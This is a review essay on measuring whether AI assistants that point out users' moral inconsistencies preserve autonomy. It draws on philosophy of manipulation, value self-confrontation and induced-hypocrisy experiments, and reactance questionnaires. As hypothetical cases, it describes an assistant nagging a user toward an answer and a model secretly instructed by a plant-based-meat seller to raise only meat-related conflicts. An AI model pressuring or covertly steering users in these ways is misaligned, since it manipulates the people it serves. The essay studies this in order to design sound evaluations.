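# How to measure whether an AI that points out a user's inconsistencies preserves the user's autonomy

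## Flagging an inconsistency, and what preserving autonomy could mean

An AI assistant flags an inconsistency when it tells a user that two of her stated views, or a view and a practice, appear to conflict. People have long done this to each other, and some researchers now want assistants to do it too. Because a user may change her mind as a result, designers have proposed safeguards, features of the conversation meant to leave her free to settle the matter herself. A user study can test whether these safeguards work only after researchers have defined "free" and decided what would count as evidence of it. A change of mind could last, if the finding in the title of *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) holds up.

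Suppose a user writes that animals should not suffer for minor human pleasures, and a few messages later writes that buying cheap factory-farmed chicken is fine. A plain flag, with no safeguards, could read: "You wrote that animals should not suffer for minor human pleasures, and also that buying cheap factory-farmed chicken is fine. Those views seem to conflict. How do you square them?"

A safeguarded flag of the same conflict takes longer. The assistant first asks, "Two things you wrote may not fit together. Would you like to look at them?" If she agrees, it repeats the two statements and says, "You could drop the principle, change your mind about the chicken, find a difference that lets you keep both, or leave it open. I wouldn't buy the chicken, but plenty of people disagree. You don't have to decide now, or at all."

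That reply lists the four resolutions. She can give up the principle and hold that small pleasures do sometimes justify animal suffering. She can give up the particular judgment and accept that buying the chicken is not fine, whether or not she keeps buying it. She can draw a distinction, such as that cheap protein on a tight budget is not a minor pleasure. Or she can leave the conflict in place.

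Logic gives no reason to prefer any of these. Her two statements contradict each other only if one adds the two premises that factory-farmed chickens suffer and that she gains no more than a minor pleasure from buying them. She can't consistently hold all four claims, but she could resolve the conflict by giving up any one of them. Leaving it unresolved isn't necessarily a mistake either, since she may accept that one of the four is false without yet knowing which.

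### The safeguards

Designers have five main safeguards to choose from:

- asking permission before raising the conflict, and dropping it if the user says no;
- naming all four resolutions, so that the flag does not present changing one's habits as the only way out;
- disclosing the model's own view, meaning the conclusion the model gives when someone puts the question to it directly;
- leaving room to decline, so that "I'd rather not decide" ends the matter;
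- giving time before a decision, for instance by taking the user's answer the next day.

Room to decline has the most evidence behind it, though all of it is indirect. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) studied a chatbot that checked in with people each morning and evening about their plans. Its coding scheme included a category for the bot insisting, which covered repeating its prompts, pushing the user toward a goal and overlooking resistance. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited the conversations from a randomised trial of a reflection agent, a chatbot that prompts people to think things through. Pressing people to decide was the only one of the agent's behaviours associated with a worse outcome. Participants it pressed more often reported more doubt at the end. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) found that people who had used the more elaborate chatbots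 were less committed to their goals and had weaker intentions to act. The paper suggests, but does not show, that explicitly offering flexibility may counteract this. None of these studies concerned moral conflicts.

The safeguards also have drawbacks. Asking permission reveals that there is a conflict, and few people can hear that without wondering what it is. Disclosing the model's view lets the user discount it, but also gives her an answer she might simply adopt.

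### Rational persuasion or manipulation

Those who regard a flag as rational persuasion point out that it works with the user's own commitments. The user supplied both the principle and the judgment, and the assistant offers no bribe, makes no threat and brings in no value she has not professed. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on the moral self-consistency of language models, treats consistency as a core requirement of ethical reasoning across rival theories: deontologists need universalizable principles, consequentialists need stable preference orderings, and virtue ethicists need integrity of character. So she has a reason to care about the conflict whichever theory she leans toward. Rossi, in *The Maieutic Machine*, suggests that an AI system may do more good by asking which values are in tension than by giving an answer. An interview in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People*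 similarly describes a proposed Socratic assistant that would not tell people what they should do. It can also be argued that flagging serves autonomy, because some accounts of autonomy require critical self-reflection, and some philosophers take that to include testing one's desires for internal consistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes.

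The opposing worry is that a flag may change her mind through something other than reasons. People feel uncomfortable when they find they have contradicted themselves, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and she may change her view only to relieve that discomfort. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

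A popular version of the bypassing account equates manipulation with hidden influence. Flagging an inconsistency could be manipulative in this sense because the user sees the flag but not how someone chose it from her many inconsistencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about advertising and nutrition labels, where the choice of information may manipulate even if every item is accurate.

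In Robert Noggle's version of the trickery account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A flag designed to leave the user with more guilt than a supermarket chicken warrants would count as manipulation. But the user and the assistant are discussing how much guilt it warrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that inducing guilt over a seriously immoral act may not be manipulative, so an experimenter who applies this account must first take a position on the ethics of factory farming.

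The pressure account is better suited to a study. Its standard examples are nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which work by making it unpleasant to refuse. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient does not take a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it to keep the relationship smooth. Politely pointing out an inconsistency once puts almost no pressure of this kind on the user, but an assistant that keeps bringing up the chicken until she gives an answer is nagging her. A researcher can find that difference in a transcript, and can ask the user about it, without deciding who is right about chickens.

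A flag is not manipulative just because it causes discomfort. Appeals to the Golden Rule also work on people's feelings, by inviting them to imagine being on the receiving end, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative. However, flags cannot all be defended on the grounds that they use only the user's own commitments. In the example, the assistant supplied the two premises that made the user's statements contradictory, and she may accept both without noticing that they were never hers.

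### Four notions of autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides self-rule into two components: a person must be capable of governing herself, and other people must not be manipulating how she deliberates and chooses. Theorists define these components differently, and a study would look for something different under each definition.

*Endorsement by higher-order desires.* Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes first-order desires, to do or not to do something, from second-order desires, to have or not to have a desire. He calls the desire that moves a person all the way to action her will. The user wants cheap chicken, but she may also want that desire not to be the one that moves her. If it moves her anyway, she resembles the unwilling addict, who can speak of "a force other than his own" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College).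 Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, and later writers took up his account as a model of autonomy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*).

A study that follows him would ask the user, after the conversation, whether she wants to be moved by the view she now holds. Asking "Is this view part of you?" would not be enough, because people acknowledge plenty of traits they would rather not have. "Are you glad to hold it?" would not work either, since many people disapprove of views that are plainly their own. A deeper objection is that whatever distorted the view may also have distorted her approval of it. If the assistant used dubious means to talk her out of eating chicken, it may also have talked her into being glad about it.

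*Non-alienation from how the view arose.* In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman holds that a person is autonomous with respect to a trait if she could reflect on it, in light of how it came about, without repudiating it. To be alienated from a trait is to feel bad about it, to feel constricted by it as though by an external force, and to want to reject it and resist its effects. His example is a revolutionary who discovers that her devotion to the cause comes entirely from a kidnapping and torture she had suppressed from memory. If that discovery would make her disavow the devotion, her autonomy is in question. An earlier version of the theory, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), makes autonomy depend on whether the person resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted had she attended to it. It also requires that nothing inhibited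 her reflection, and that the reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

For Christman, the test is whether the user would disown the view in light of how she came to hold it. She can dislike how that happened without disowning the view, just as someone can think her upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave her. So a study would show the user how the change came about, including the transcript and any instructions the developer had given the model, and then ask whether she wants to disown the view. Finding the assistant irritating would not settle the question. Someone other than the assistant should ask, since pressure that keeps her from considering alternatives would also spoil her reflection. A review of his later book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that merely hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement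 for autonomy. A study that has the user actually look back at least avoids guessing what she would have felt.

Autonomy can mean experienced volition, as it does in self-determination theory. Ryan and Deci's *Self-Determination Theory* (2022) calls this a "theory of human motivation and well-being", and the theory counts autonomy among people's basic psychological needs. Deci and Ryan (2008) describe autonomous motivation as acting with a full sense of volition and choice, and controlled motivation as acting with an experience of pressure and demand toward specific outcomes. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) describes the opposite of autonomy as regulation without self-endorsement. The theory is also used in chatbot design. In the trial behind *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, researchers used it to explain why writing alone might leave people with more ownership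 of their reflections than answering to an agent does. *Autonomy-supporting chatbots* (Basar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) addresses the endorsement of volitional behaviour change.

Here a study would ask the user, soon after the conversation, how much choice and how much pressure she felt. This is the easiest of the four notions to measure, but if the AI steers her without her noticing, her ratings won't reflect it.

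If autonomy means *independence from another's will*, it depends on whose will decided the outcome, regardless of how the user felt about it. Philosophers disagree about how much independence autonomy requires. Some say people must form their desires free from external constraint, especially by other people. Critics reply that this disqualifies anyone who freely chooses a life under another's authority, such as a soldier or a nun. *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (Enoch, 2022) distinguishes sovereignty, roughly having the say over one's own affairs, from non-alienation.

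A study of independence would compare users' final views with the model's. If one user gives up chicken after talking to a model that disfavours eating it, that doesn't show the model influenced her, since she might have made the same decision by herself. The evidence has to come from comparing groups. If users of a model with the opposite leaning end up on the opposite side, the model's leaning partly determines what users conclude.

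The four notions can give different results for the same person. Suppose a user feels cornered when she gets a plain flag, and she gives up chicken afterward. Months later she is glad of the change. When she rereads the conversation, she still finds the assistant tiresome but doesn't want to give up her new view. The conversation infringed her autonomy if we judge by experienced volition, but the view is her own if we judge by higher-order endorsement or non-alienation.

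Now suppose she has a conversation with every safeguard on the list except an honest disclosure, on a service whose owner sells plant-based meat and has instructed the model to raise only conflicts about meat. She feels entirely free and approves of her new view, so she counts as autonomous under both experienced volition and higher-order endorsement. Then she learns of the instruction, feels duped and wants to be rid of the view. On Christman's account she was never autonomous with respect to that view, because learning of the instruction would have made her reject it at any point. She also fails the independence criterion if the instruction decided the outcome.

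In a third version, she declines to decide and the assistant drops the subject. She keeps buying chicken, but now wishes that her desire for it did not move her. She felt no pressure, and nobody imposed their will on her. By Frankfurt's standard, though, she is worse off than before, when she may have had no second-order desire about chicken. Christman considers an ironic acceptance of one's inner tensions inevitable and perhaps healthy, so his verdict depends on whether she shrugs at the habit or despises it. He also discusses the charge that reflection can damage what it examines. In his example, a woman announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if the commitment comes out stronger, the announcement may shake the relationship. A flag starts this kind of review without the user having planned one.

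### Terms for the experiments

To find out whether safeguards make a difference, researchers need to compare people who had them with people who did not. Randomisation means that a computer assigns each participant to a conversation at random. Any other differences between the groups, such as how much people care about animals or how easily they feel pushed, are then due to chance and even out with enough participants. The control condition is the conversation or activity used for comparison. Using a flag without safeguards as the control isolates the effect of the safeguards, while using a conversation with no flag would show the effect of flagging.

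*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* shows why it matters which variables a trial randomizes. The trial randomly assigned people to use the agent or to write alone, so a difference between those groups is evidence about the agent. It did not randomize how often the agent demanded that a participant decide. Participants who were already full of doubt may have prompted more of these demands, so the demands may not have caused the doubt.

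A standardised effect size expresses a difference between groups in units of the ordinary spread among people. The usual version divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

Suppose users rate how much pressure they feel from 1 to 7, and the average is 3.4 after a plain flag and 3.0 after a safeguarded one, with a standard deviation of 1.6 (these numbers are invented). The standardised effect is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 60% of plain-flag users report more pressure than the average safeguarded user, compared with 50% if there were no difference. An effect of that size is hard to see in any one person. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* calls its own trial's effects modest in standardised terms but argues that they still matter because reflection tools reach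 very large numbers of people.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A questionnaire on autonomy has little construct validity if people give high marks to any polite assistant. Randomisation doesn't fix this, because even a perfectly run trial with such a questionnaire would show only that safeguards make an assistant seem polite.

The main difficulty is construct validity, because no instrument observes autonomy directly. In *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, Bradshaw and Ryan list behavioural, neurologic and phenomenological indicators of autonomy, and hold that a few self-report items are often enough. That is plausible for experienced volition, since the person who had the experience is the one to ask. It is much less plausible for independence from another's will, which the user of the plant-based-meat service would have sincerely reported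 despite lacking it. Ratings of pressure miss influence that the user didn't feel, and the conversation itself can produce the user's later approval. Comparing users' conclusions with the model's view cannot distinguish people who yielded from people who heard a good argument. A study needs several measures because they fail in different ways, so comparing them may reveal an error in one.

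## Earlier experiments that confronted people with their own inconsistencies

Psychologists were pointing out people's inconsistencies to them decades before chatbots could. Most of this work draws on the theory that people try to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of finding that they have contradicted themselves. Bran and Vaidis (2020), in *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State*, compare this discomfort to hunger, which drives an animal to look for food. According to Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni (2022), in *Consistent or inconsistent?*, people can reduce it by changing the behaviour, changing the belief, or finding a justification that makes the mismatch bearable. So the theory predicts that people will respond to a conflict, but not which of these responses they will choose.

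Two experimental procedures resemble an AI pointing out a user's inconsistency. In value self-confrontation, an experimenter points out a tension in how people rank their values. In induced hypocrisy, people advocate a norm and then recall times they broke it.

### Value self-confrontation

Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist at Michigan State University, began this work in 1966. He wanted to make people aware of inconsistencies they already had but had not noticed, as an AI assistant does when it points one out. Other researchers usually created the inconsistency themselves, by getting people to act against their attitudes or by telling them that people important to them disagreed with them.

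McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, describes the standard session:

1. Students rank 18 values, among them freedom, equality, salvation and a comfortable life, by their importance to themselves.
2. They rank the same values as they think the average student at their university would.
3. The experimenter shows them how 298 fellow students actually ranked the values, with freedom first and equality eleventh. He says this suggests that students care much more about their own freedom than about other people's.
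4. Students compare the table with their own ranking, then say whether they sympathise with the civil rights movement and whether they are involved in it.
5. A second table splits the earlier students by their position on civil rights. Those who had joined a demonstration ranked freedom sixth and equality fifth, while those who did not sympathise ranked them second and seventeenth. The experimenter suggests that opponents of civil rights may care about their own freedom and be indifferent to everyone else's.
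6. Students compare themselves with the second table, answer questions about the session, and mark whether they are satisfied with where they put each value.

A student could reasonably dispute the interpretation. Ranking freedom above equality is not a contradiction, and the survey describes freedom as independence and free choice without specifying whose. The experimenter added the premise that students meant their own. In Rokeach's theory, the conflict was instead between a low ranking of equality and the student's picture of himself as fair-minded. But he assumed that students saw themselves this way, and McLellan concedes that nobody in this line of research had yet measured it. Whatever the conflict was, students heard something much harsher than the question "How do you square them?"

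The session seems to have had a lasting effect. In the largest study, which Rokeach reported in 1971 and 1973, treated students had moved equality up by 1.91 places after three weeks, 2.30 after three to five months and 2.68 after fifteen to seventeen months. Control students, who had only ranked their own values, had moved it up by 0.68, 0.71 and 0.32. Treated students also moved freedom up, by 1.48, 1.16 and 1.59 places, compared with about 0.2 for the controls. At the last test, 176 treated students and 147 controls remained. McLellan reports that treated students were also significantly more likely to do things such as joining the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and that the researchers tracked such behaviour for up to 21 months.

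These results are remarkable for a single classroom session, but the control students heard no message about equality. So we can't tell from the study whether treated students changed because they noticed an inconsistency or because a researcher had told them that ranking equality low was selfish.

Other attempts had mixed results. McLellan describes an earlier study by Rokeach in which treated students still ranked equality higher after three months, and two further experiments whose effects were still present after about a month. Waddell tried to make Black students at a southern university more militant in a 1971 experiment, but failed. Waddell told them that students who ranked "a world at peace" first seemed to care more about peace than about the oppression of Black people. Their rankings differed from the control group's immediately afterward, but not after three or six weeks. McLellan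 attributes the early difference to participants responding as they seemed to be expected to.

Later psychologists have mostly treated values as hard to change. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, call values relatively stable, partly because people tend to be satisfied with the ones they have. Evidence of lasting change is rare in this later work, largely because researchers have seldom checked for it. The paper reviews 25 experiments published between 1998 and 2019, and only two tested people after a delay, one at four weeks and one at three months. The four-week experiment found a lasting effect (d = 0.43), but its half-hour session mixed appeals to consistency with outright persuasion.

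### Which part of the session changed the rankings

Rokeach's session gives students their own rankings, other students' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation together. McLellan wanted to know which of these mattered. He had 300 white students rank their values, and three weeks later he randomly assigned them to the full session, one of three versions with a part missing, or a control session. Four weeks later, 287 of them came back and ranked the values again. Black students also took part, but McLellan left them out of the analysis because he was studying white students' racial values.

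In the version without interpretation, the experimenter still singled out freedom and equality and described the tables, but he asked students to write down what they thought the figures meant. In the version without peers' rankings, he gave the usual interpretation and told students how he expected values and civil rights to be related, without citing data about other students. In the version without self-ranking, students saw the tables and heard the interpretation but did not rank their own values that day. Control students ranked the values, filled in a questionnaire about right and wrong, and saw the average rankings without comment.

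The table gives the average rank of each value at the final test, adjusted for students' initial rankings. A lower number means students considered the value more important.

| Session | Students | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full session | 56 | 7.55 | 4.87 |
| Without self-ranking | 57 | 8.60 | 4.33 |
| Without interpretation | 62 | 9.17 | 5.52 |
| Without peers' rankings | 58 | 9.14 | 5.95 |
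| Control | 54 | 9.42 | 5.75 |

Students who had the full session ranked equality 1.87 places higher than the controls did and freedom 0.88 places higher, and both differences were significant. When the session left out self-ranking, students ranked freedom a significant 1.42 places higher than the controls did, but the 0.82-place difference on equality did not reach the usual threshold for significance. The versions without interpretation and without peers' rankings produced no significant change in either value.

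Either of these two versions could still have had a real effect of about one place on equality's rank, because McLellan's test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.6 of a place for each equality difference. But the full session's effect on equality was about 1.6 places larger than that of either version, which is hard to attribute to chance. The effect of the version without self-ranking was not clearly larger than that of either.

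The students who had to interpret the figures for themselves are the most relevant to an AI that flags an inconsistency and lets the user draw her own conclusions. They had their own rankings in front of them, and the experimenter had told them which two values to look at. Four weeks later they ranked equality about where the controls did. This suggests that social comparison and the experimenter's interpretation mattered more than seeing the conflict. The version without self-ranking also supports this, because it still raised freedom's ranking even though it left out the student's own ranking, which was half of the supposed conflict.

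McLellan reads his results differently. He argues that students know their own values well enough without ranking them again. He thinks other students' rankings convince them that labels such as "equality" name something they really value, and the interpretation stops them from avoiding an uncomfortable discovery. In his view, the experimenter only triggers a change that students must make to maintain their self-image, and doesn't persuade anyone.

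This account has trouble explaining why freedom rose. The experimenter had suggested that students cared too much about their own freedom compared with other people's, so we would expect them to lower freedom, raise equality, or both. In the version without self-ranking, freedom rose by more than equality did, and the gap the experimenter had criticized was wider than among the controls (4.27 places versus 3.67).

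Social comparison can explain the rise in freedom's ranking. The table of averages put freedom second because only one value had a better average. The typical student didn't necessarily rank it second, and the controls' average rank for it was 5.75. Many students would have concluded that they valued freedom less than their peers did, and could have moved it up to match. The same explanation doesn't work for equality, which the table put tenth. Explaining that rise requires either the second table, in which civil rights activists ranked equality highly, or the suggestion that people who rank it low are selfish.

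A later experiment contradicts McLellan's on the role of peers. Paris (1980), in *Group Influence and Cognitive Consistency as Determinants of Value Change*, compared four treatments with a control:

- suggesting an inconsistency without citing anyone else's rankings;
- showing the rankings of a group that students might identify with, and nothing more;
- using that group's rankings to suggest an inconsistency;
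- repeating Rokeach's procedure.

Only the treatment that didn't mention anyone else raised students' ranking of equality significantly more than the control. The repeat of Rokeach's procedure did not, and Paris found no evidence that a reference group influenced anyone, so we should be cautious about crediting social comparison. There is better evidence that interpretation matters. In both experiments, the ranking of equality didn't change when students saw rankings but nobody told them what those rankings implied.

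An assistant could give the user a peer group with one sentence, such as "Most people who care about animals avoid factory-farmed chicken," or an interpretation, such as "So you only care about animals when it's cheap." If she then stops buying chicken, her own two statements may have had little influence on her decision.

### Whether the method works in only one direction

Rokeach's group believed that self-confrontation could move values only toward a person's existing self-image. If true, this would be reassuring, because pointing out an inconsistency could make a user more like the person she thinks she is but could not make a kind person callous. In *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, Grube (1976) tested the idea on students who had ranked equality between 13th and 18th. He expected the low ranking to clash with some students' self-image and fit that of others. Five weeks after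 a session designed to raise equality's ranking, it had risen significantly only among the students for whom he expected a clash.

Grube's result suggests that confrontation has little effect on people who have no conflict to discover. It doesn't show that values can move in only one direction, because his treatment tried only to raise the importance people gave to equality, never to lower it.

Russo and colleagues describe an experiment by Maio and colleagues that pushed different groups toward different values. Participants ranked their values and compared the result with a fictitious average ranking by their peers. The kind of value at the top of the peer ranking varied by group. One group's target was concern for others, and another's was personal success and dominance. Participants then read a short essay on why the target value was important and wrote about why their peers might esteem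 it. Overall, the target values gained importance and the opposing values lost it. The essay makes this a poor test of confrontation on its own. Still, the researchers chose the direction of change by inventing the peer ranking, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people move only toward who they already think they are.

### Induced hypocrisy

Self-confrontation shows people a conflict between two of their values, or between a value and their self-image, while induced hypocrisy shows them a conflict between a norm they support and what they do, as when a user objects to animal suffering but buys chicken. In Bran and Vaidis's version of induced hypocrisy, 102 French students read seven quotations about protecting the environment and wrote a short essay in favour of it. They then recalled harmful things they had done in the past month, marked which of seven harmful acts they had committed,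 such as driving a short distance, and noted when and where. Control students wrote the same essay but recalled things they had done to help the environment.

This procedure has a better record than Rokeach's. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies. People who went through the procedure had stronger intentions to follow the norm than people in control conditions, and were more likely to act on it. For intentions, Bosone and colleagues quote a pooled correlation of r = 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.46), apparently from this meta-analysis. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to a standardised effect of about d = 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.04).

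It is less clear that discomfort produces the change. Priolo and colleagues could not say whether the procedure causes discomfort, because too few studies had measured it. In Bran and Vaidis's experiment, students who recalled their harmful acts rated the pleasantness of their mood at 1.98 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4, and control students rated theirs at 2.19. The difference was not significant, and both groups were in a fairly good mood. Among the students who recalled harmful acts, those who recalled more felt worse. Bran and Vaidis also criticise the usual questionnaire, which asks how uncomfortable, uneasy and bothered people feel, because most answers fall near the bottom of its scale and people who feel guilty or ashamed may give the same answers as people who feel dissonance. A user might plausibly change her mind only to relieve her discomfort, but these experiments provide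 little direct evidence that this happens.

Priolo and colleagues also found that recalling transgressions can be enough to strengthen people's intentions to follow a norm and make them follow it more, even if they haven't endorsed it first. If that is right, people may be responding to a reminder that they behaved badly rather than to a contradiction between things they have said or done. Or they may already accept the norm, so that recalling a lapse brings it to mind without anyone stating it. Either way, a researcher who wants to attribute an effect to the inconsistency needs a comparison group that gets only the reminder. For that group in the chicken example, the assistant would mention what the user buys without quoting what she wrote about animals.

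Bosone and colleagues' null result with 222 participants is useful because they measured more than intentions. Everyone read a text about carbon emissions that stressed individual responsibility. One group then reported how often they had failed to do six environmentally friendly things in the past month, a second group reported how often they had done them, and the control group reported neither. On a 1-to-7 scale, intentions to do better averaged 5.39 in both the group that recalled failures and the control group. If the groups were about the same size, this result rules out an effect larger than roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is below the low end of the pooled estimate. The two groups may have had the same average partly because the control group had also read the text.

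The people who recalled their failures did, however, report more negative emotions, averaging 2.66 on a five-point scale against 1.93 in the control group, a standardised difference of about 0.8. They also agreed more that changing their lifestyle was unnecessary (2.62 against 1.94). Some of them seem to have resolved the conflict by deciding that the norm was too demanding. If we measured only intentions, we would conclude that the confrontation had no effect and overlook the possibility that it pushed some people toward giving up the principle.

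*Subjective Norm Rather Than Social Norm in the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm* (Mauduy and Mange, 2023) followed people for longer. The participants were 191 pupils, aged about 14, in eight classes at two French schools. Pupils in three classes listed reasons why society disapproves of bullying, and pupils in another three listed reasons why the adults at their school do. Both groups then answered questions about six ways they had stood by while someone was bullied. The remaining two classes only filled in the questionnaire about what they would do in future.

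On a five-point scale, intentions to help the victim averaged 3.31 in the control classes, 3.49 in the classes that wrote about society and 3.68 in those that wrote about adults at school. A month later, the averages were 3.34, 3.44 and 3.66. In an analysis that also included intentions not to stay passive, the upward trend across the three conditions was significant both times, although its estimated size fell from 0.39 to 0.23. All pupils in a class were in the same condition, so differences between classes could explain some of the trend. The pupils also reported their intentions rather than their actual behavior.

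Pupils recalled the same kind of lapse in both hypocrisy conditions, but the effect was larger when they had first thought about disapproval from adults they knew. Mauduy and Mange suggest that people feel more threatened by falling short of what people close to them expect. As in McLellan's experiment, other people's opinions seem to have affected the result, and the pupils may have become more consistent partly to keep their teachers' approval. Someone who values independence from another's will would not count that in the procedure's favour.

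### What these experiments left unmeasured

All of these researchers wanted a particular outcome, such as students valuing equality, driving less or standing up for victims, and they judged the procedure by how far people moved toward it. Bosone and colleagues came closest to recording the other resolutions, because they asked people why they didn't change. Mauduy and Mange recognise that pupils might reduce their dissonance by morally disengaging from bullying, and they recommend steering pupils toward the intended behaviour after the procedure. That is sensible advice for a school trying to stop bullying, but it conflicts with naming all four resolutions and leaving the choice to the user.

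The researchers also didn't measure whether people felt free. The closest thing they measured was discomfort, but a person can feel bad about her own conduct without feeling pushed. McLellan mentions an experiment by Rokeach and Cochrane in which a face-to-face session changed values as much as an anonymous classroom session did. Students may have felt far more pressure face to face, but the equal change in values doesn't show whether they did.

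The researchers also did not ask people later whether they were glad to have changed. At the end of Rokeach's session, students marked whether they were satisfied with how they had initially ranked each value. Rokeach wanted to detect the dissatisfaction that he thought would cause a change.

McLellan's students could not have given an informed answer to Christman's test anyway, because they never found out how their new values had come about. He told them in an information sheet that the researchers did not intend to deceive or manipulate anyone. When he called them back for the final test, he hid his attempt to change their values by saying that he had revised the questionnaires in response to their comments. The booklet they received at the end did not mention the attempt either.

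None of the experiments compared a confrontation that had safeguards with the same confrontation without them. In McLellan's study, participants in every group could withhold information or withdraw, so the results cannot show whether being able to decline makes a difference.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to an assistant that points out their inconsistencies and then measured an autonomy outcome, though a recent or unpublished one may exist. The closest work covers only part of the question. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is about moral change, and *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* is about a reflection agent but not moral conflicts. Researchers have also built chatbots around motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The best available evidence on pointing out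 inconsistencies is indirect and comes mostly from students and schoolchildren whom a researcher was trying to improve.

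## Felt pressure during the conversation

Felt pressure is the user's report that something pushed her toward a particular answer, or toward giving an answer at all. Researchers can collect it with a few rating questions within minutes of the conversation. Pointing out an inconsistency can cause both pressure and discomfort, so the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose the assistant has just quoted the user's statements about animal suffering and cheap chicken. If it adds, "Surely you can't go on buying it," it is pressing her toward a particular answer. If it instead asks, "So which is it?" and repeats the question until she picks a side, it is pressing her to answer, but not toward either side. If it stops after quoting the statements, she may still feel bad because she has noticed that she pays for something she objects to.

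Pressure toward a particular answer counts against her autonomy because it makes the other answers unpleasant to give, whether or not they are right. If the assistant pushes her to stop buying chicken, she can continue only by defying it. If she then buys chicken out of spite, the pressure has still determined her choice. Pressure to give any answer at all rules out one of the four resolutions, which is to leave the conflict in place, and it rushes the other three. Working out whether cheap protein on a tight budget is a minor pleasure takes longer than saying yes or no.

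A user can feel discomfort at the conflict itself without anyone pushing her. She might feel the same if she found the two statements in her own diary, and pleasing someone wouldn't relieve it. Someone who never felt this discomfort would find it harder to govern herself, because she would have no warning when her habits conflicted with her principles. An assistant can still cause discomfort unfairly, for instance by exaggerating what the chickens go through. The user would feel much the same whether or not it exaggerated, so a researcher has to read what the assistant wrote to judge whether the discomfort was warranted.

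A study could ask about these experiences separately by having users rate statements such as "The assistant wanted me to reach a particular answer," "I felt I had to give an answer" and "It bothered me to see my two statements side by side." Nobody has validated these items. Researchers have used the established questionnaires for longer, but they wrote them for other situations.

### Existing questionnaires

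People experience psychological reactance when they think someone is threatening their freedom to choose. It motivates them to restore that freedom, sometimes by doing what they were told not to do. Dillard and Shen (2005) wrote four items to measure how threatening a persuasive message seems. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) used items from this work, such as "The message threatened my freedom to choose" and "The message tried to pressure me." Dillard and Shen treated reactance itself as a blend of anger and negative thoughts, so researchers measure it with further items on how angry, irritated, annoyed or aggravated a message made people.

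Reactance theory predicts that people first perceive a threat and then react to it. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, found that this sequence fitted data from 955 people better than the alternatives they tested. This is a reason to report the threat items separately from the anger items, and the threat items are more useful here. *New Directions in Reactance Research*, an overview of several studies, describes an experiment by Bessarabova and colleagues in which guilt directly raised the anger part of reactance, so a user who feels guilty about the chicken could score high on anger even if nobody pushed her.

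The threat items suit a message that argues for something, so they should pick up pressure toward a particular answer, but they may miss pressure to settle on any answer at all. If the assistant has asked a user four times to make up her mind, she may not agree that it threatened her freedom to choose, since it kept demanding that she choose.

Ratings of threat also depend on who reads the message and what they were doing just before. Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) argue that committed consumers react worse to assertive ads because they feel more pressure to comply. Similarly, a user who cares deeply about animals may report more pressure than an indifferent user after reading the same message. Randomisation deals with this when a study compares groups, but not when it compares individuals. An auxiliary analysis in *The reactive spiral* (2024) suggests that people perceived more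 threat in a restrictive message if they had just done an unrelated writing task that provoked reactance. A study should therefore avoid irritating participants before the AI flags an inconsistency, and ask about pressure directly afterwards.

The *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022), a set of questionnaires from self-determination theory, includes a five-item subscale for pressure and tension. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rate how true it is that they felt tense, felt pressured, were anxious, were very relaxed, and did not feel nervous at all. The researcher subtracts each of the last two ratings from 8, so that a higher number always means more tension, then averages all five.

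Only one of those items mentions pressure, so the subscale can score a tense user who doesn't feel pressured above a calm user who does. Suppose one user is upset at having contradicted herself but doesn't feel pushed. She scores 5 on each of the four tension items and 1 on feeling pressured, which averages 4.2. Another user calmly notices that the assistant is pressuring her. She scores 2 on each of the tension items and 6 on feeling pressured, which averages 2.8.

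Researchers could report only the one relevant item, but according to the inventory's documentation, several items consistently outperform a single one. The item also doesn't identify the source of the pressure, which may be the user's own exacting standards. A version for interactions between two people includes the item "I felt pressured while interacting with this person," which at least links the pressure to the other person.

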